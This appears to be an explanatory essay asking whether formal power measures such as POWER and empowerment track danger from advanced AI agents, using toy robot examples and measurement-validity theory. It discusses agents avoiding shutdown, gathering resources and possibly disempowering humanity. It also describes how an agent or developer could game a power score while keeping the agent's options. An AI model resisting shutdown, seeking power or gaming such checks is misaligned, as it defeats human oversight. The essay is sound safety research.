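# Do Formal Measures of Power Track the Danger Posed by Advanced Agents?

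## What would a measure of power have to do to track danger?

In AI safety research, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring something about, and its power is roughly how much it could bring about. Several researchers have written formulas that express this power as a number. One kind of formula averages how well an agent could do across many possible goals. Another measures how much information its actions could carry into its surroundings, and a third measures how reliably the people nearby could still reach their own goals. Researchers have proposed these numbers as warning signs, penalties during training and safety goals. Even if the mathematics is sound, the numbers can have little to do with danger, so it helps to settle early what would count as tracking danger.

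Interest in measuring power grew out of an informal argument. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so it would rate that outcome very low, and Omohundro expected it to act strongly to prevent it. It would also have a reason to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because these help with chess as they do with almost everything else. Its goal includes no concern for anyone it hurts in the process.

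In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He added that an agent without easy ways of turning raw matter into something useful may not find hoarding it worth the effort, and that even when an agent has reason to pursue these goals, we can't predict from that which specific actions it will take.

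As Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, power plays little explicit part in either account. Tarsney argues that many if not all of the listed goals are still forms of power. Survival, for example, gives an agent at least some power to pursue its goals, whereas destruction would leave it with none.

The thesis is hard to check in this verbal form. "A wide range of goals" doesn't specify how wide, and sceptics can answer that people who worry about this are projecting human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute with a formal theory in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Once every situation has a number for power, one can work out whether agents with very different goals head for the situations with higher numbers. This makes the question definite, though philosophers still dispute the answer.

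### A robot with two doors

Turner and colleagues work with a Markov decision process, which models an agent's situation as a set of states, the actions available in them, and the probabilities with which each action leads to new states. For example, a robot in a hallway has to take one of two doors. The left door leads to a state called Off, which the robot can never leave. The right door leads to a workshop with a garden beyond it, and the robot can stay in either place or move between the two. Every move in this example succeeds with certainty, but in another model a door might jam one time in ten.

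A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, such as "take the right door, go on to the garden, stay there". A reward function gives each state a number and so represents a goal. Say the garden earns 1 per step, Off earns 0.6 (the designers like to save electricity), and the other two states earn nothing. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards along the path but counts later ones for less. The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less, and the value of a policy from a starting state is

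R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where R(s₀) is the reward of the starting state, R(s₁) that of the next one, and so on. The optimal value of a state is the largest sum that any policy can reach from it, and a policy that reaches it is optimal.

With γ at 0.5, the left door is worth 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 0.6. The garden is two steps away, so it is worth 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5, and the optimal policy is to shut down. With γ at 0.9, the left door is worth 5.4 and the garden 8.1, so the optimal policy is to avoid the switch. The optimal policy changes at γ = 0.6 because later rewards count for more, not because the robot's goal has come to include survival.

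The goal can vary too. Suppose the reward is 1 at one of the three places where the robot can come to rest, and 0 everywhere else. The left door is best if the reward is at Off, and the right door is best if it is at the workshop or the garden. Staying on is therefore best for two of the three goals, because more resting places lie on that side. Turner and colleagues prove theorems that generalise this count. Their measure, POWER, averages optimal value over many reward functions, with some corrections. It is based on a philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Optimal value under one reward function expresses how well the agent could achieve one goal, and the average covers the range.

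### A switch that may not work

Empowerment, the main rival to POWER, is defined without rewards. It is based on mutual information, which measures how much an observer learns about one thing by looking at another. The unit is the bit, the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose someone in another room tosses a coin to decide whether to set a switch up or down, and an observer sees only the lamp. If the switch works, the lamp settles the matter, and the mutual information between switch and lamp is one bit. If the wire is broken, the lamp reveals nothing, and the figure is zero. A loose wire falls in between. Say the lamp ends up in the wrong state one time in ten, whichever way the switch points. In general

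I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S)

where H(A) is the uncertainty about the action beforehand, in bits, and H(A | S) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the result. Here the observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and ends with about 0.47, so the lamp conveys about 0.53 bits.

If the person in the other room always leaves the switch up, the mutual information drops to zero even though the switch works, because there is nothing to learn about the choice. Empowerment is therefore the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions would give, so it measures what the agent's actions could do, whatever the agent actually does. It also doesn't depend on what the switch controls, so a working switch for a reading lamp and one for a city's water pumps both carry one bit.

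### What danger depends on

How much harm to expect from an agent depends on at least four things:

- capability, or what the agent can do;
- disposition, or what it tends to do with that capability;
- exposure, or who would suffer if it did the wrong thing;
- safeguards, or what stands in its way.

A power score mainly measures capability, but danger also depends on an agent's goals and on whom its actions could harm. Two robots at the same spot in a hallway get the same score, even if one is rewarded for reaching Off and shuts itself down, while the other is rewarded for reaching the garden and never will. If the garden held a hospital ward's backup generator, and a robot parked there drained it, patients would be at risk, but the score would stay the same because the map of states and moves would not have changed.

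A measure of power may reflect some safeguards and miss others. If the modeller includes a locked door or a guard with a hand on the switch, it changes the probabilities in the model, and the score reflects it. An operator who reads the logs every Friday and could halt the whole operation probably doesn't appear in the model at all.

POWER describes an agent's position more than its skill, because it is based on optimal value, which assumes the best possible policy. A robot that has never found the garden gets the same POWER in the hallway as one that knows the way. For a weak system, POWER could therefore greatly overstate what the system can do.

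Tarsney identifies two further premises that an argument for catastrophe needs, once one grants that agents tend to seek power. The first is that developers will find it hard to be confident, before they deploy a system, that training has removed this tendency. The second is that a superhuman agent that values power as a means would pose catastrophic risks. He gives several reasons one might hold the second premise. The agent might succeed in disempowering humanity, which would itself be a catastrophe. It might use its power for final goals that are ruinous for people. Or the methods it uses to get power might cause the damage. Tarsney is not sure how much weight the full argument deserves.

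No score supplies these premises. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, but they acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking POWER disempowers anyone else.

### Four tests for a score

A power score may still be a useful sign of danger, because a measurement of one thing can be good evidence about another. Psychologists have spent decades studying how to tell when it is, since nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used the word "construct" for a postulated attribute that test performance is assumed to reflect. Construct validity is the degree to which the test does reflect that attribute.

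Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, they need more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. They could check whether the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and whether they are unrelated to career aims. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of laws that ties a construct to other constructs and to observations a nomological network, and they hold that without one there is nothing to validate. In their words, "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". A power score could therefore support one inference but not another.

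Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas into computer science and found that people often confuse a construct with its operationalization, the procedure used to measure it. The confusion seems to persist, since *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that people who evaluate AI systems have given construct validity only limited attention. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree. Four questions drawn from these aspects matter most for measures of power.

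A measure of power would have to capture the concept it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach describe American health programmes that ranked patients by expected cost of care as a proxy for need. Black and white patients with similar needs had run up very different costs because their access to care differed, and in one such model only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Cost was easy to count, but it did not capture need. With power, the concept itself is unsettled. Tarsney observes that in ordinary speech the word can mean the ability to bring about what one desires, while a prediction made in ignorance of an agent's goals needs a notion that does not depend on them. A score can also reflect things unrelated to power. If a modeller merges the workshop and the garden into a single state called On, the share of goals that favour the right door falls from two in three to one in two,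 even though the robot has not changed.

One test is whether rival measures agree. Turner and colleagues report that POWER matches intuition in some situations where empowerment does not, so by their account the two already disagree. Cronbach and Meehl warn that such a mismatch alone cannot show whether the fault lies in one measure, the other, or the concept. Agreement can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It counts arrests in place of crimes, and it would probably agree with other tools that do the same. Similarly, POWER and empowerment both start from a model of states and transitions, so both omit whatever the modeller left out.

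A measure of power has to predict something outside its own formula, either how agents behave or who comes to harm. Success in predicting behaviour would not show that it predicts harm. A theorem that optimal policies move towards high POWER is part of the network, but it is not an observation. Turner and colleagues say that their results cover only optimal policies in finite models, and that they expect later work to extend them to the policies real systems learn. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions about very different behaviours than to repeated success with similar ones, so testing a measure in fifty small grid worlds with the same layout would add little to testing it in one.

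A measure of power would have to keep tracking danger once decisions depend on it. Many American school districts scored teachers by changes in their students' test results and used the scores to decide on resources and jobs. According to Jacobs and Wallach, schools then manipulated the scores and teachers taught to the test. Cronbach and Meehl cite the psychologist Harold Gulliksen's distinction between coaching that raises test scores by improving pupils' actual schoolwork, in which case the test is a good measure, and coaching that improves only test-taking, in which case it is a poor one. An agent under pressure to score low could make the equivalent of a real improvement by giving up options, or it could do the equivalent of test-taking by finding states that the model rates low while its options remain. A developer whose product launch depends on the score could also lower it by merging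 some states in the model.

### Three uses of a score

How much of this a score must satisfy depends on how people use it. If they use it for description, such as comparing two positions in a grid world, it mostly has to capture the concept, and a mistake leads to little more than a wrong sentence in a paper. Predicting what an agent will do or whom it will hurt requires evidence from agents and people as well as proofs. People can also use a score to decide whether to release a system, or as a reward in training. Training is probably the most demanding use, because an optimiser searches for any way to raise its reward, including by exploiting gaps between the score and what it is meant to measure.

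Evidence that a measure suits one use does not show that it suits another. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a kitchen designer who sets the height of a countertop by a person's standing height. If the person uses a wheelchair, the counter will be out of reach even if the measurement is accurate to the millimetre.

Cronbach and Meehl write that until the evidence for a psychological test is in, its user has no justification for basing final decisions on it, and it can serve at best as a source of suggestions for other evidence to confirm. There seems to be no reason to hold a formula used to decide whether to release an AI system to a lower standard.

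## How do the formal measures turn future options into a number?

The simplest way to turn someone's options into a number is to count them. Economists have studied this idea closely because they wanted to compare how much freedom different situations offer. In the usual set-up, which Ryan (2012) describes in the lecture slides *Freedom*, a person's options form an opportunity set, and a freedom ranking determines which of two such sets offers at least as much freedom as the other. Ryan notes that this takes the full list of possible options as given and so leaves out "negative freedoms", such as freedom from interference by other people.

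In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) started from three conditions that such a ranking could plausibly meet:

- All sets with a single option offer the same freedom. A commuter who can only take the bus has no choice, and neither has one who can only take the train.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

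They proved that any consistent ranking that meets all three conditions must rank sets only by their number of options. By the second condition, the bus and train together rank above the bus alone. By the third, adding the same further options to both sets preserves that order, so a set always ranks higher when a new option joins it. For sets of equal size, compare {bus, train} with {bike, car}. The bus alone ties with the bike alone, so {bus, train} ties with {bike, train}. The train alone ties with the car alone, so {bike, train} ties with {bike, car}. Swapping one option at a time like this can turn any set into any other set of the same size without changing its rank.

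The same steps also lead to a strange result. Suppose someone could travel by bus, in a red car, or in a blue car that differs from the red one only in its paint. The bus alone ties with the blue car alone. When the red car is added to both, {bus, red car} ties with {blue car, red car}, although most people would say that the first pair offers more choice. The problem probably comes from the third condition, because a red car adds a lot for someone who has only a bus and almost nothing for someone who already has a blue car.

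Counting also ignores how good the options are. The economist Amartya Sen, among others, objected that under this rule a choice among three dreadful options gives as much freedom as a choice among three excellent ones. Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle", so their theorem can be read as a warning about its conditions as much as a case for the rule. Later economists tried ranking sets by how far apart their options lie, or counting only the options whose loss would matter. Ryan mentions rules that use outside information, such as the value to a person of the best option in the set. Such a rule answers Sen's objection but requires someone to supply the values.

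Empowerment and POWER face the same choice. Empowerment stays close to counting, while POWER brings in values by averaging over many possible goals.

### Empowerment as the capacity of a channel

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open and have never worked out how owning it would affect their lives. Salge and colleagues suggest that people value being prepared, and they present empowerment as a way to measure preparedness. The measure came out of work on biology and robotics, and its developers did not set out to measure danger to other people. They hoped that an animal or robot with no particular task would do well by seeking states with high empowerment, and they wanted one formula for cases as different as money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's social status and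 the sugar around a bacterium.

The formula is

E = max I(A; S)

where S is now what the agent's own sensors register after its action A, and the maximum runs over the probabilities of its actions. Information theorists call this quantity the channel capacity. A channel is anything that carries a signal, such as a telephone line, and its capacity is the most information that it can carry reliably. With empowerment, the sender is the agent when it acts and the receiver is the same agent a little later.

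For empowerment, the link between action and result has to be causal. If a robot puts up an umbrella whenever the sky darkens, its action will correlate with rain, but it has no control over the rain. Computing empowerment therefore means working out what the robot's sensors would register if it chose its actions independently of the weather.

Control often takes more than one action, so researchers usually work with n-step empowerment, where A is a sequence of n actions and S is the sensor reading at the end. In most of this work, the agent fixes the sequence in advance and doesn't check its sensors again until the sequence ends. Salge and colleagues report an example in which letting the agent react along the way raised its empowerment, though they expect the difference to be small in most cases.

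If every action has one certain outcome, the formula reduces to a count. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H again stands for uncertainty in bits. When outcomes are certain, the action settles the result and the second term is zero. What remains is to make the result as uncertain as possible, which happens when all reachable states are equally likely. The agent can arrange this by picking one action sequence for each reachable state and choosing among those sequences at random. With k reachable states, the uncertainty is then log₂ k bits, and so is the empowerment.

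Salge and colleagues illustrate empowerment with a maze of 10 by 10 cells. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of five actions, but many of them end in the same cell. Five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most cramped cells, where the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the best connected, where it can reach 46.

Because the logarithm rises with k, empowerment in such a world ranks positions exactly as the counting rule in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem does. The objections to counting therefore apply to empowerment too. For example, a corridor with ten identical broom cupboards scores higher than one with a pharmacy, a library and an exit.

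Taking the maximum over action probabilities matters most when many actions have the same effect. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) describe an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent chooses each action with equal probability, an observer can nearly always guess the result, and the mutual information is just over 0.05 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms; one bit is about 0.69 nats.) The mutual information reaches its maximum of one bit when the agent chooses the odd action half the time and divides the other half among the remaining 99. The agent therefore counts as having two distinct choices, however many actions duplicate one of them.

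When actions have uncertain outcomes, two of them may lead to overlapping sets of states, and they then count as something between one option and two. Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as the logarithm of the *effective* number of states that an agent can bring about. In a small example with three states and two actions, the effective number for a single step is 1.71 in one state, where the actions' possible outcomes overlap. It is exactly 2 in another state, where the two actions never have the same outcome. The third state is absorbing, meaning the agent can never leave it, so the effective number is 1 at every horizon and empowerment is zero.

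Giving every sequence the same probability can understate how much choice the agent has, as the state with two distinct outcomes shows. Over five steps there are 32 sequences, and most of them end in the absorbing state. Equal probabilities therefore lower the effective number to 1.14, from 2 with the best probabilities.

Researchers find those probabilities with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probabilities and calculates how much the outcomes of each sequence differ from the mixture of all outcomes. It then raises the probability of the sequences with the most distinctive outcomes, lowers the others, and repeats until the result barely changes. The method is reliable but takes a lot of computation. An agent with five moves has 3,125 sequences at five steps and almost ten million at ten, so in practice the horizon often depends on the available computing power.

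### POWER as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues define their measure as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s at discount rate γ, and R(s) is the reward of the state itself. The average runs over reward functions, and whoever uses the measure has to specify a distribution, that is, how likely each reward function is.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward just for starting in s, whatever it does next. What remains is γ times the reward at the next step, plus γ² times the reward after that, and so on. These weights add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so a higher γ would inflate every score. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1. POWER is then the average reward per step that an agent could get from the next step on, with nearer steps weighted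 more heavily unless γ is very close to 1.

For the robot in the hallway, the goal that gave the garden a reward of 1 produced an optimal value of 8.1 with γ at 0.9, and the hallway earned nothing. Multiplying 8.1 by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.9, because the robot earns nothing during its one step in the workshop, which has a weight of 0.1, and then earns 1 at every step in the garden. POWER is the average of these results over all the goals in the distribution.

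Turner and colleagues often use a distribution that gives each state an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. They use it to calculate POWER for three states of a small abstract map. Two of these behave like Off and the workshop in the robot's building. To match the third, suppose the building also has a kitchen with a balcony. The robot can stay in the kitchen indefinitely, but if it goes out onto the balcony, it has to return to the kitchen at the next step.

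At Off, the robot has no choices. It gets the same reward at every step, and that reward is a random number between 0 and 1, which averages 1/2, so POWER is 1/2.

From the workshop, the robot can find out which of two rewards is higher, go there and stay. The higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the workshop's POWER is 2/3. Like the score for Off, this doesn't depend on γ.

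The kitchen falls in between. At the next step the robot can have the better of two rewards, worth 2/3 on average. At the step after that it will be in the kitchen either way, because it has either stayed or had to come back, and the kitchen's reward is 1/2 on average. The two cases then alternate for ever. The steps with a real choice carry 1/(1 + γ) of the total weight and the others carry γ/(1 + γ), so

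POWER(kitchen) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

If γ is close to 0, only the next step matters and the kitchen scores nearly as high as the workshop. As γ approaches 1, the kitchen's score falls toward 7/12, or about 0.58.

| Starting place | Empowerment, at any horizon | POWER | POWER at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 bits | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Kitchen | 1 bit | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.59 |
| Workshop | 1 bit | 2/3 | 0.67 |

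Empowerment is the same for the kitchen and the workshop. After any number of steps, a robot that started in the kitchen can choose to be in the kitchen or on the balcony, and one that started in the workshop can choose to be in the workshop or the garden. Each can reach two places, so empowerment is one bit in both cases. The kitchen robot can reach the balcony at any time but can't stay there, and empowerment doesn't reflect this because it counts only final positions.

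Scores for states can also be used to compare actions. Turner and colleagues define one action as seeking more POWER than another if it leads to a state with higher POWER, or higher POWER on average when the outcome is uncertain. This definition is relative, so no score marks the point where power-seeking begins. They also define a version of POWER for agents of limited competence, which replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows.

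### Where the two measures part

Turner and colleagues give further cases in which, they argue, empowerment gives the wrong answer. In one of them, empowerment never settles on a value as the horizon grows. For example, a ferry sails from its home port to one of two islands and has to return at the next step. After one step the captain could be on either island, so empowerment is one bit. After two steps the ferry is back in port whatever the captain chose, and empowerment is zero. It keeps alternating between these values at longer horizons, so the ferry has no long-run empowerment, even though the captain's situation is stable. POWER does have a limit here, which is 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because the captain gets the better of two islands half the time and the port the other half.

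In another pair of cases, a traveller first takes a coast road or a forest road and then arrives in one of two towns, where the journey ends. In the first country, the coast road leads only to the harbour town and the forest road only to the market town. In the second, each road leads to both towns. In both countries the traveller can be on either road after one step and in either town at any later step, so empowerment is the same at every horizon. But a traveller who wants to see the coast and end up in the market town can do so only in the second country. With γ at 0.5 and independent uniform rewards, POWER is about 0.62 in the first country and 0.67 in the second.

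These examples are evidence against one form of empowerment more than against the whole idea. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that it could be repaired by measuring how much information an agent's policy gives about its entire path instead of its final position. The first country offers two paths and the second offers four, so the repaired measure would give them one bit and two bits. It would also distinguish the kitchen, which has two possible paths, from the workshop, which has three.

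The repaired measure would still count paths, whether or not they are useful. One of the three paths from the workshop alternates forever between the workshop and the garden. No goal of the kind considered here makes that path the single best choice, because a robot that prefers one of the two places does better to stay there. The path would raise the repaired empowerment from one bit to about 1.58 bits, but it adds nothing to POWER. The main advantage of POWER over a count seems to be that an option adds to the score only to the extent that some goal would make use of it.

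In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) repeats the comparison and cautiously concludes that POWER "seems better". Turner helped develop POWER, however, and the comparison uses maps that its developers chose and judges the scores by whether they match intuition. The maps also leave out the limits of an agent's sensors, which empowerment handles better. Empowerment depends on what the sensors can pick up, whereas POWER assumes that the agent can tell which state it is in. For a machine with poor sensors, that difference could matter more than whether it can stay on a balcony.

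### What the person measuring decides

Both formulas need inputs that the agent's situation doesn't fully determine. For empowerment, someone has to choose how many steps to look ahead. Suppose one robot is in the middle of a cell of 3 by 3 squares and another is in the middle of a large field. In one step, each can reach five squares, counting the one it is on, so both have an empowerment of 2.32 bits. In two steps, the robot in the cell can reach nine squares and the robot in the field can reach thirteen, so the robot in the field has higher empowerment.

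A longer horizon can capture limits that a short one misses, such as a prison wall, but a horizon that is too long hides the differences between positions. Salge and colleagues note that with a horizon of 100 steps, an agent in a maze of 100 cells could reach every cell from every other, so all positions would have the same empowerment. The agent would then have no reason to prefer the middle of the maze to a dead-end passage. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

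Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment for its arbitrary horizon. POWER does not need a horizon, but it does need a discount rate, γ, which someone has to choose unless they already know how much weight the agent gives to the future. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a lobby has doors to ten different rooms, and every room has a trapdoor that drops the robot into the same sealed basement one step later. A landing elsewhere leads to only two rooms, but the robot can stay in either for good. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the landing has a POWER of 2/3 at any discount rate. The lobby's POWER is (1 − γ) × 10/11 + γ/2, because the best of ten random rewards is 10/11 on average and the basement's average reward is 1/2. The lobby therefore scores higher until γ reaches about 0.59, after which the landing does. Changing the horizon also reverses the empowerment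 ranking. At one step, empowerment is 3.32 bits in the lobby and 1 bit on the landing, but at two steps it falls to zero in the lobby and stays at 1 bit on the landing.

A discount rate γ close to 1 also makes POWER nearly equal in neighboring states. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a robot's POWER can change by no more than 0.01 when it moves from a charging dock to the control room next to it, whatever the control room gives access to. The difference is small because a robot in the dock is already only one step away from the control room.

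An agent's empowerment depends on what it can sense as well as what it can do. Salge and colleagues describe a flat grid with a box in the middle. If the agent can push the box but can't sense where it is, its five-step empowerment is the same everywhere on the grid. If it gets a sensor for the box, its empowerment rises near the box, even though it can do exactly the same things to the world as before. Two routes to the same square may leave the box in different places, and the agent can now tell these results apart. If the box can't be moved, it lowers empowerment on nearby squares by blocking the agent's way, and a sensor for it makes no difference.

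Including too much in the sensor variable S also distorts empowerment. If S included a perfect memory of the agent's own actions, the agent could distinguish every action sequence from every other, even if they all ended in the same place. Its empowerment would be the logarithm of the number of sequences, wherever it stood. Comparing two scores therefore requires knowing what S includes in each case.

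An agent's empowerment also depends on what it knows about its starting point. Say a robot is in one of two rooms with equal probability. In one, a switch turns the lamp on when it is up; in the other, when it is down. If the robot can't tell the rooms apart, either position gives light half the time, so its empowerment is zero. If it knows which room it is in, its empowerment is one bit. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that being able to tell its situations apart never lowers an agent's average empowerment. Someone who assumes that a machine knows the whole state of the world may therefore overestimate its empowerment.

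The most consequential input to POWER is probably the distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues point out that the dead end has the highest POWER of all if the agent is certain to have the goal of being there, with a reward of 1 at the dead end and 0 everywhere else. In the robot's building, Off would then score 1 and the workshop 0. These scores make sense, because a robot that can only ever want to be off has everything it could want at Off, but they show that a state's POWER depends on the distribution used.

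Turner and colleagues deal with this by moving the rewards around. Put the single reward of 1 in each of the building's six places in turn (hallway, Off, workshop, garden, kitchen and balcony). Off has more POWER than the workshop in one case, less in two cases, and the same in the other three. In general, they prove that if the options at one state include a copy of the options at another, the richer state comes out ahead in at least as many of these rearrangements as it comes out behind. This holds for any distribution with bounded rewards, so it doesn't depend on the uniform one. It does give every rearrangement one vote, and they acknowledge in a footnote that people may in practice be more likely to specify some goals than others. A user who wants one number still has to pick a distribution. (Individual power, a measure of people's ability to reach their own goals, depends similarly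 on a list of candidate goals.)

The last input is the description of states, and its effect is easiest to see in a special case. Suppose that an agent can freely reach n end states and stay in whichever it likes, that γ is 1, and that rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. (At γ = 1 the formula itself breaks down, but Turner and colleagues show that POWER approaches a definite limit.) Time spent on the way no longer matters, and POWER is the average of the best of n random rewards. The best is below some number x only if all n are, which has probability xⁿ, and the average works out at

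POWER = n/(n + 1)

Under these assumptions, POWER is 1/2 for one end state, 2/3 for two and 10/11 for ten. It depends only on the number of end states and rises with that number, so it ranks sets of end states in the same order as Pattanaik and Xu's rule.

Suppose a robot can end up in a workshop or a garden, and the modeller splits the garden into ten states, one for each flower bed. The number of end states rises from 2 to 11 and POWER from 2/3 to 11/12, although the robot, the building and the garden have not changed. Empowerment would rise from 1 bit to 3.46 bits if the robot's sensors could tell the flower beds apart.

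The size of the jump again depends on the distribution. If each state has a reward of 1 with a probability of one in a hundred and 0 otherwise, the same relabelling raises POWER from about 0.02 to about 0.10, a fivefold increase. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, eleven end states will score at least as high as two, but the gap between the scores has no fixed meaning. The maximum possible score also depends on the number of states. According to Turner and colleagues, POWER can't exceed the highest reward on the map, averaged over the distribution. With uniform rewards, that limit is 4/5 for a map of four states and 0.999 for one of 999, so a score of 0.75 is close to the maximum on the small map but well below it on the large one.

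Unlike a plain count, POWER can correct for this, because rewards don't have to be independent. If the modeller draws one reward and gives it to all ten flower beds, the best of the eleven end states is no better on average than the best of the original two, and POWER goes back to 2/3. Rewards that are similar but not identical would give a value in between, much as most people would treat the red car and the blue one. But the modeller then has to decide which states are alike and for what purposes, because the formula doesn't specify this.

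## Does a higher score predict what an agent will do?

A POWER score describes a position, but what an agent does there also depends on its goal. To connect the two, Turner and colleagues prove a theorem that, under certain conditions, an action that keeps more options open is optimal for at least as many reward functions as one that keeps fewer open. How well this predicts a real agent's behaviour depends on what the theorem counts.

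### Counting goals

The robot in the hallway started with a goal that gave a reward of 1 for the garden, 0.6 for Off, and 0 for the hallway and the workshop. Rearranging these four numbers among the four places gives twelve different goals, including the original. Turner and colleagues call such a set an orbit and compare its members to voters. Each goal counts as a vote for whichever door is optimal under it.

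With γ at 0.5, five of the twelve goals favour the left door, which leads to Off. If Off and the workshop swap rewards, each of the five turns into a goal that favours the right door:

| Goal that favours the left door | The same goal after the swap |
|---|---|
| Off 1, hallway 0.6 | Workshop 1, hallway 0.6 |
| Off 1, workshop 0.6 | Workshop 1, Off 0.6 |
| Off 1, garden 0.6 | Workshop 1, garden 0.6 |
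| Hallway 1, Off 0.6 | Hallway 1, workshop 0.6 |
| Garden 1, Off 0.6 | Garden 1, workshop 0.6 |

The swap works for any reward values. If the left door is strictly better, Off must have a higher reward than the workshop, since the robot could have gone right and stayed in the workshop. After the swap, the workshop has the higher reward of the two, so going right and staying there is better than shutting down. Different goals stay different after the swap, because swapping back recovers the original. Each goal that favors the left door therefore has its own matching goal that favors the right door, so at least as many goals favor the right door as the left.

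In this orbit, the two goals that split the rewards between the hallway and the garden also favor the right door, so seven goals favor it and five don't. When γ is 0.9, the robot's original goal switches to favoring the right door, making the split eight to four.

As with POWER scores, the general theorem requires the larger region to contain a copy of the smaller region's options, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns every possible course through the smaller region into one through the larger. The agent must also have no other way into either region. These conditions are hard to meet. For example, if one workshop door jams one time in ten and nothing in the other region does, the copy may no longer be exact.

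Turner and colleagues have another result, with looser conditions, for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Only the places where such an agent could end up matter to it. If there are several places where it could stay for good, then for each one, at least as many goals in every orbit favour ending up somewhere else as favour ending up there. Shutdown is one such place, and because the agent can't leave it, an agent that wants to end up elsewhere has to avoid it. In a Pac-Man example, a ghost is about to kill the player on the left, and thousands of possible endings lie to the right. More goals favour going right, even though most of the goals counted have nothing to do with the game's scoring.

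The same result applies to every other resting place, so it also implies that the robot tends not to settle in the garden. This makes the result much less useful for predicting where an agent will go than for predicting where it probably won't stay.

Some environments don't produce this tendency. Suppose a program fills a page of fixed length one letter at a time, and its goal concerns only the finished page. Every first letter leaves the same number of finished pages possible, so no letter has an advantage, however capable the program is. The tendency depends on which states can be reached from which others, so anyone applying the theorem has to show that the environment has the required structure.

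### What "most" means

When Turner and colleagues write that most reward functions favour an action, they mean a majority within each orbit, which is the set of reward functions made by rearranging the same rewards among states. That majority may be a reasonable guide to what to expect if nothing is known about how an agent got its goal, but designers don't assign rewards to states at random.

Suppose a company builds a hundred robots that should switch themselves off at the end of a shift, and succeeds with 95 of them. Those 95 robots take the left door, although the vote with γ at 0.9 was eight to four for the right. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the vote gives a probability only if every rearrangement of a goal is equally likely, which is plainly false in this company.

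Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That could well be true, but it is a separate claim about how hard the designers' task is, and the count of arrangements doesn't settle it. If 40 of the hundred robots ended up with the wrong goal, the vote would be informative about those 40 only if their goals had gone wrong at random.

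Each majority also applies to only one comparison. Most arrangements may give the kitchen more POWER than Off, and most may give the workshop more POWER than the kitchen, but these need not be the same arrangements.

### A higher score that most goals avoid

The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it. Turner and colleagues prove this with a small map in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The action leading to the higher score is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, and the other with a probability of 2/3. These figures assume independent uniform rewards and γ approaching 1.

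A building with the following layout gives the same numbers. From the entrance, one door leads to a lounge and the other to a stairwell. Once in the lounge, the robot can stay for good or go on to the stairwell. From the stairwell, it must go to a library or a studio, where it stays.

A robot in the lounge has three places where it could end up and a robot in the stairwell has two, which gives scores of 3/4 and 2/3. Yet the lounge is the best place for only one goal in three. For the other two, the best place is the library or the studio, and the robot does better to take the stairwell door at once, because going through the lounge would put it for a step in a room that is worse for its goal.

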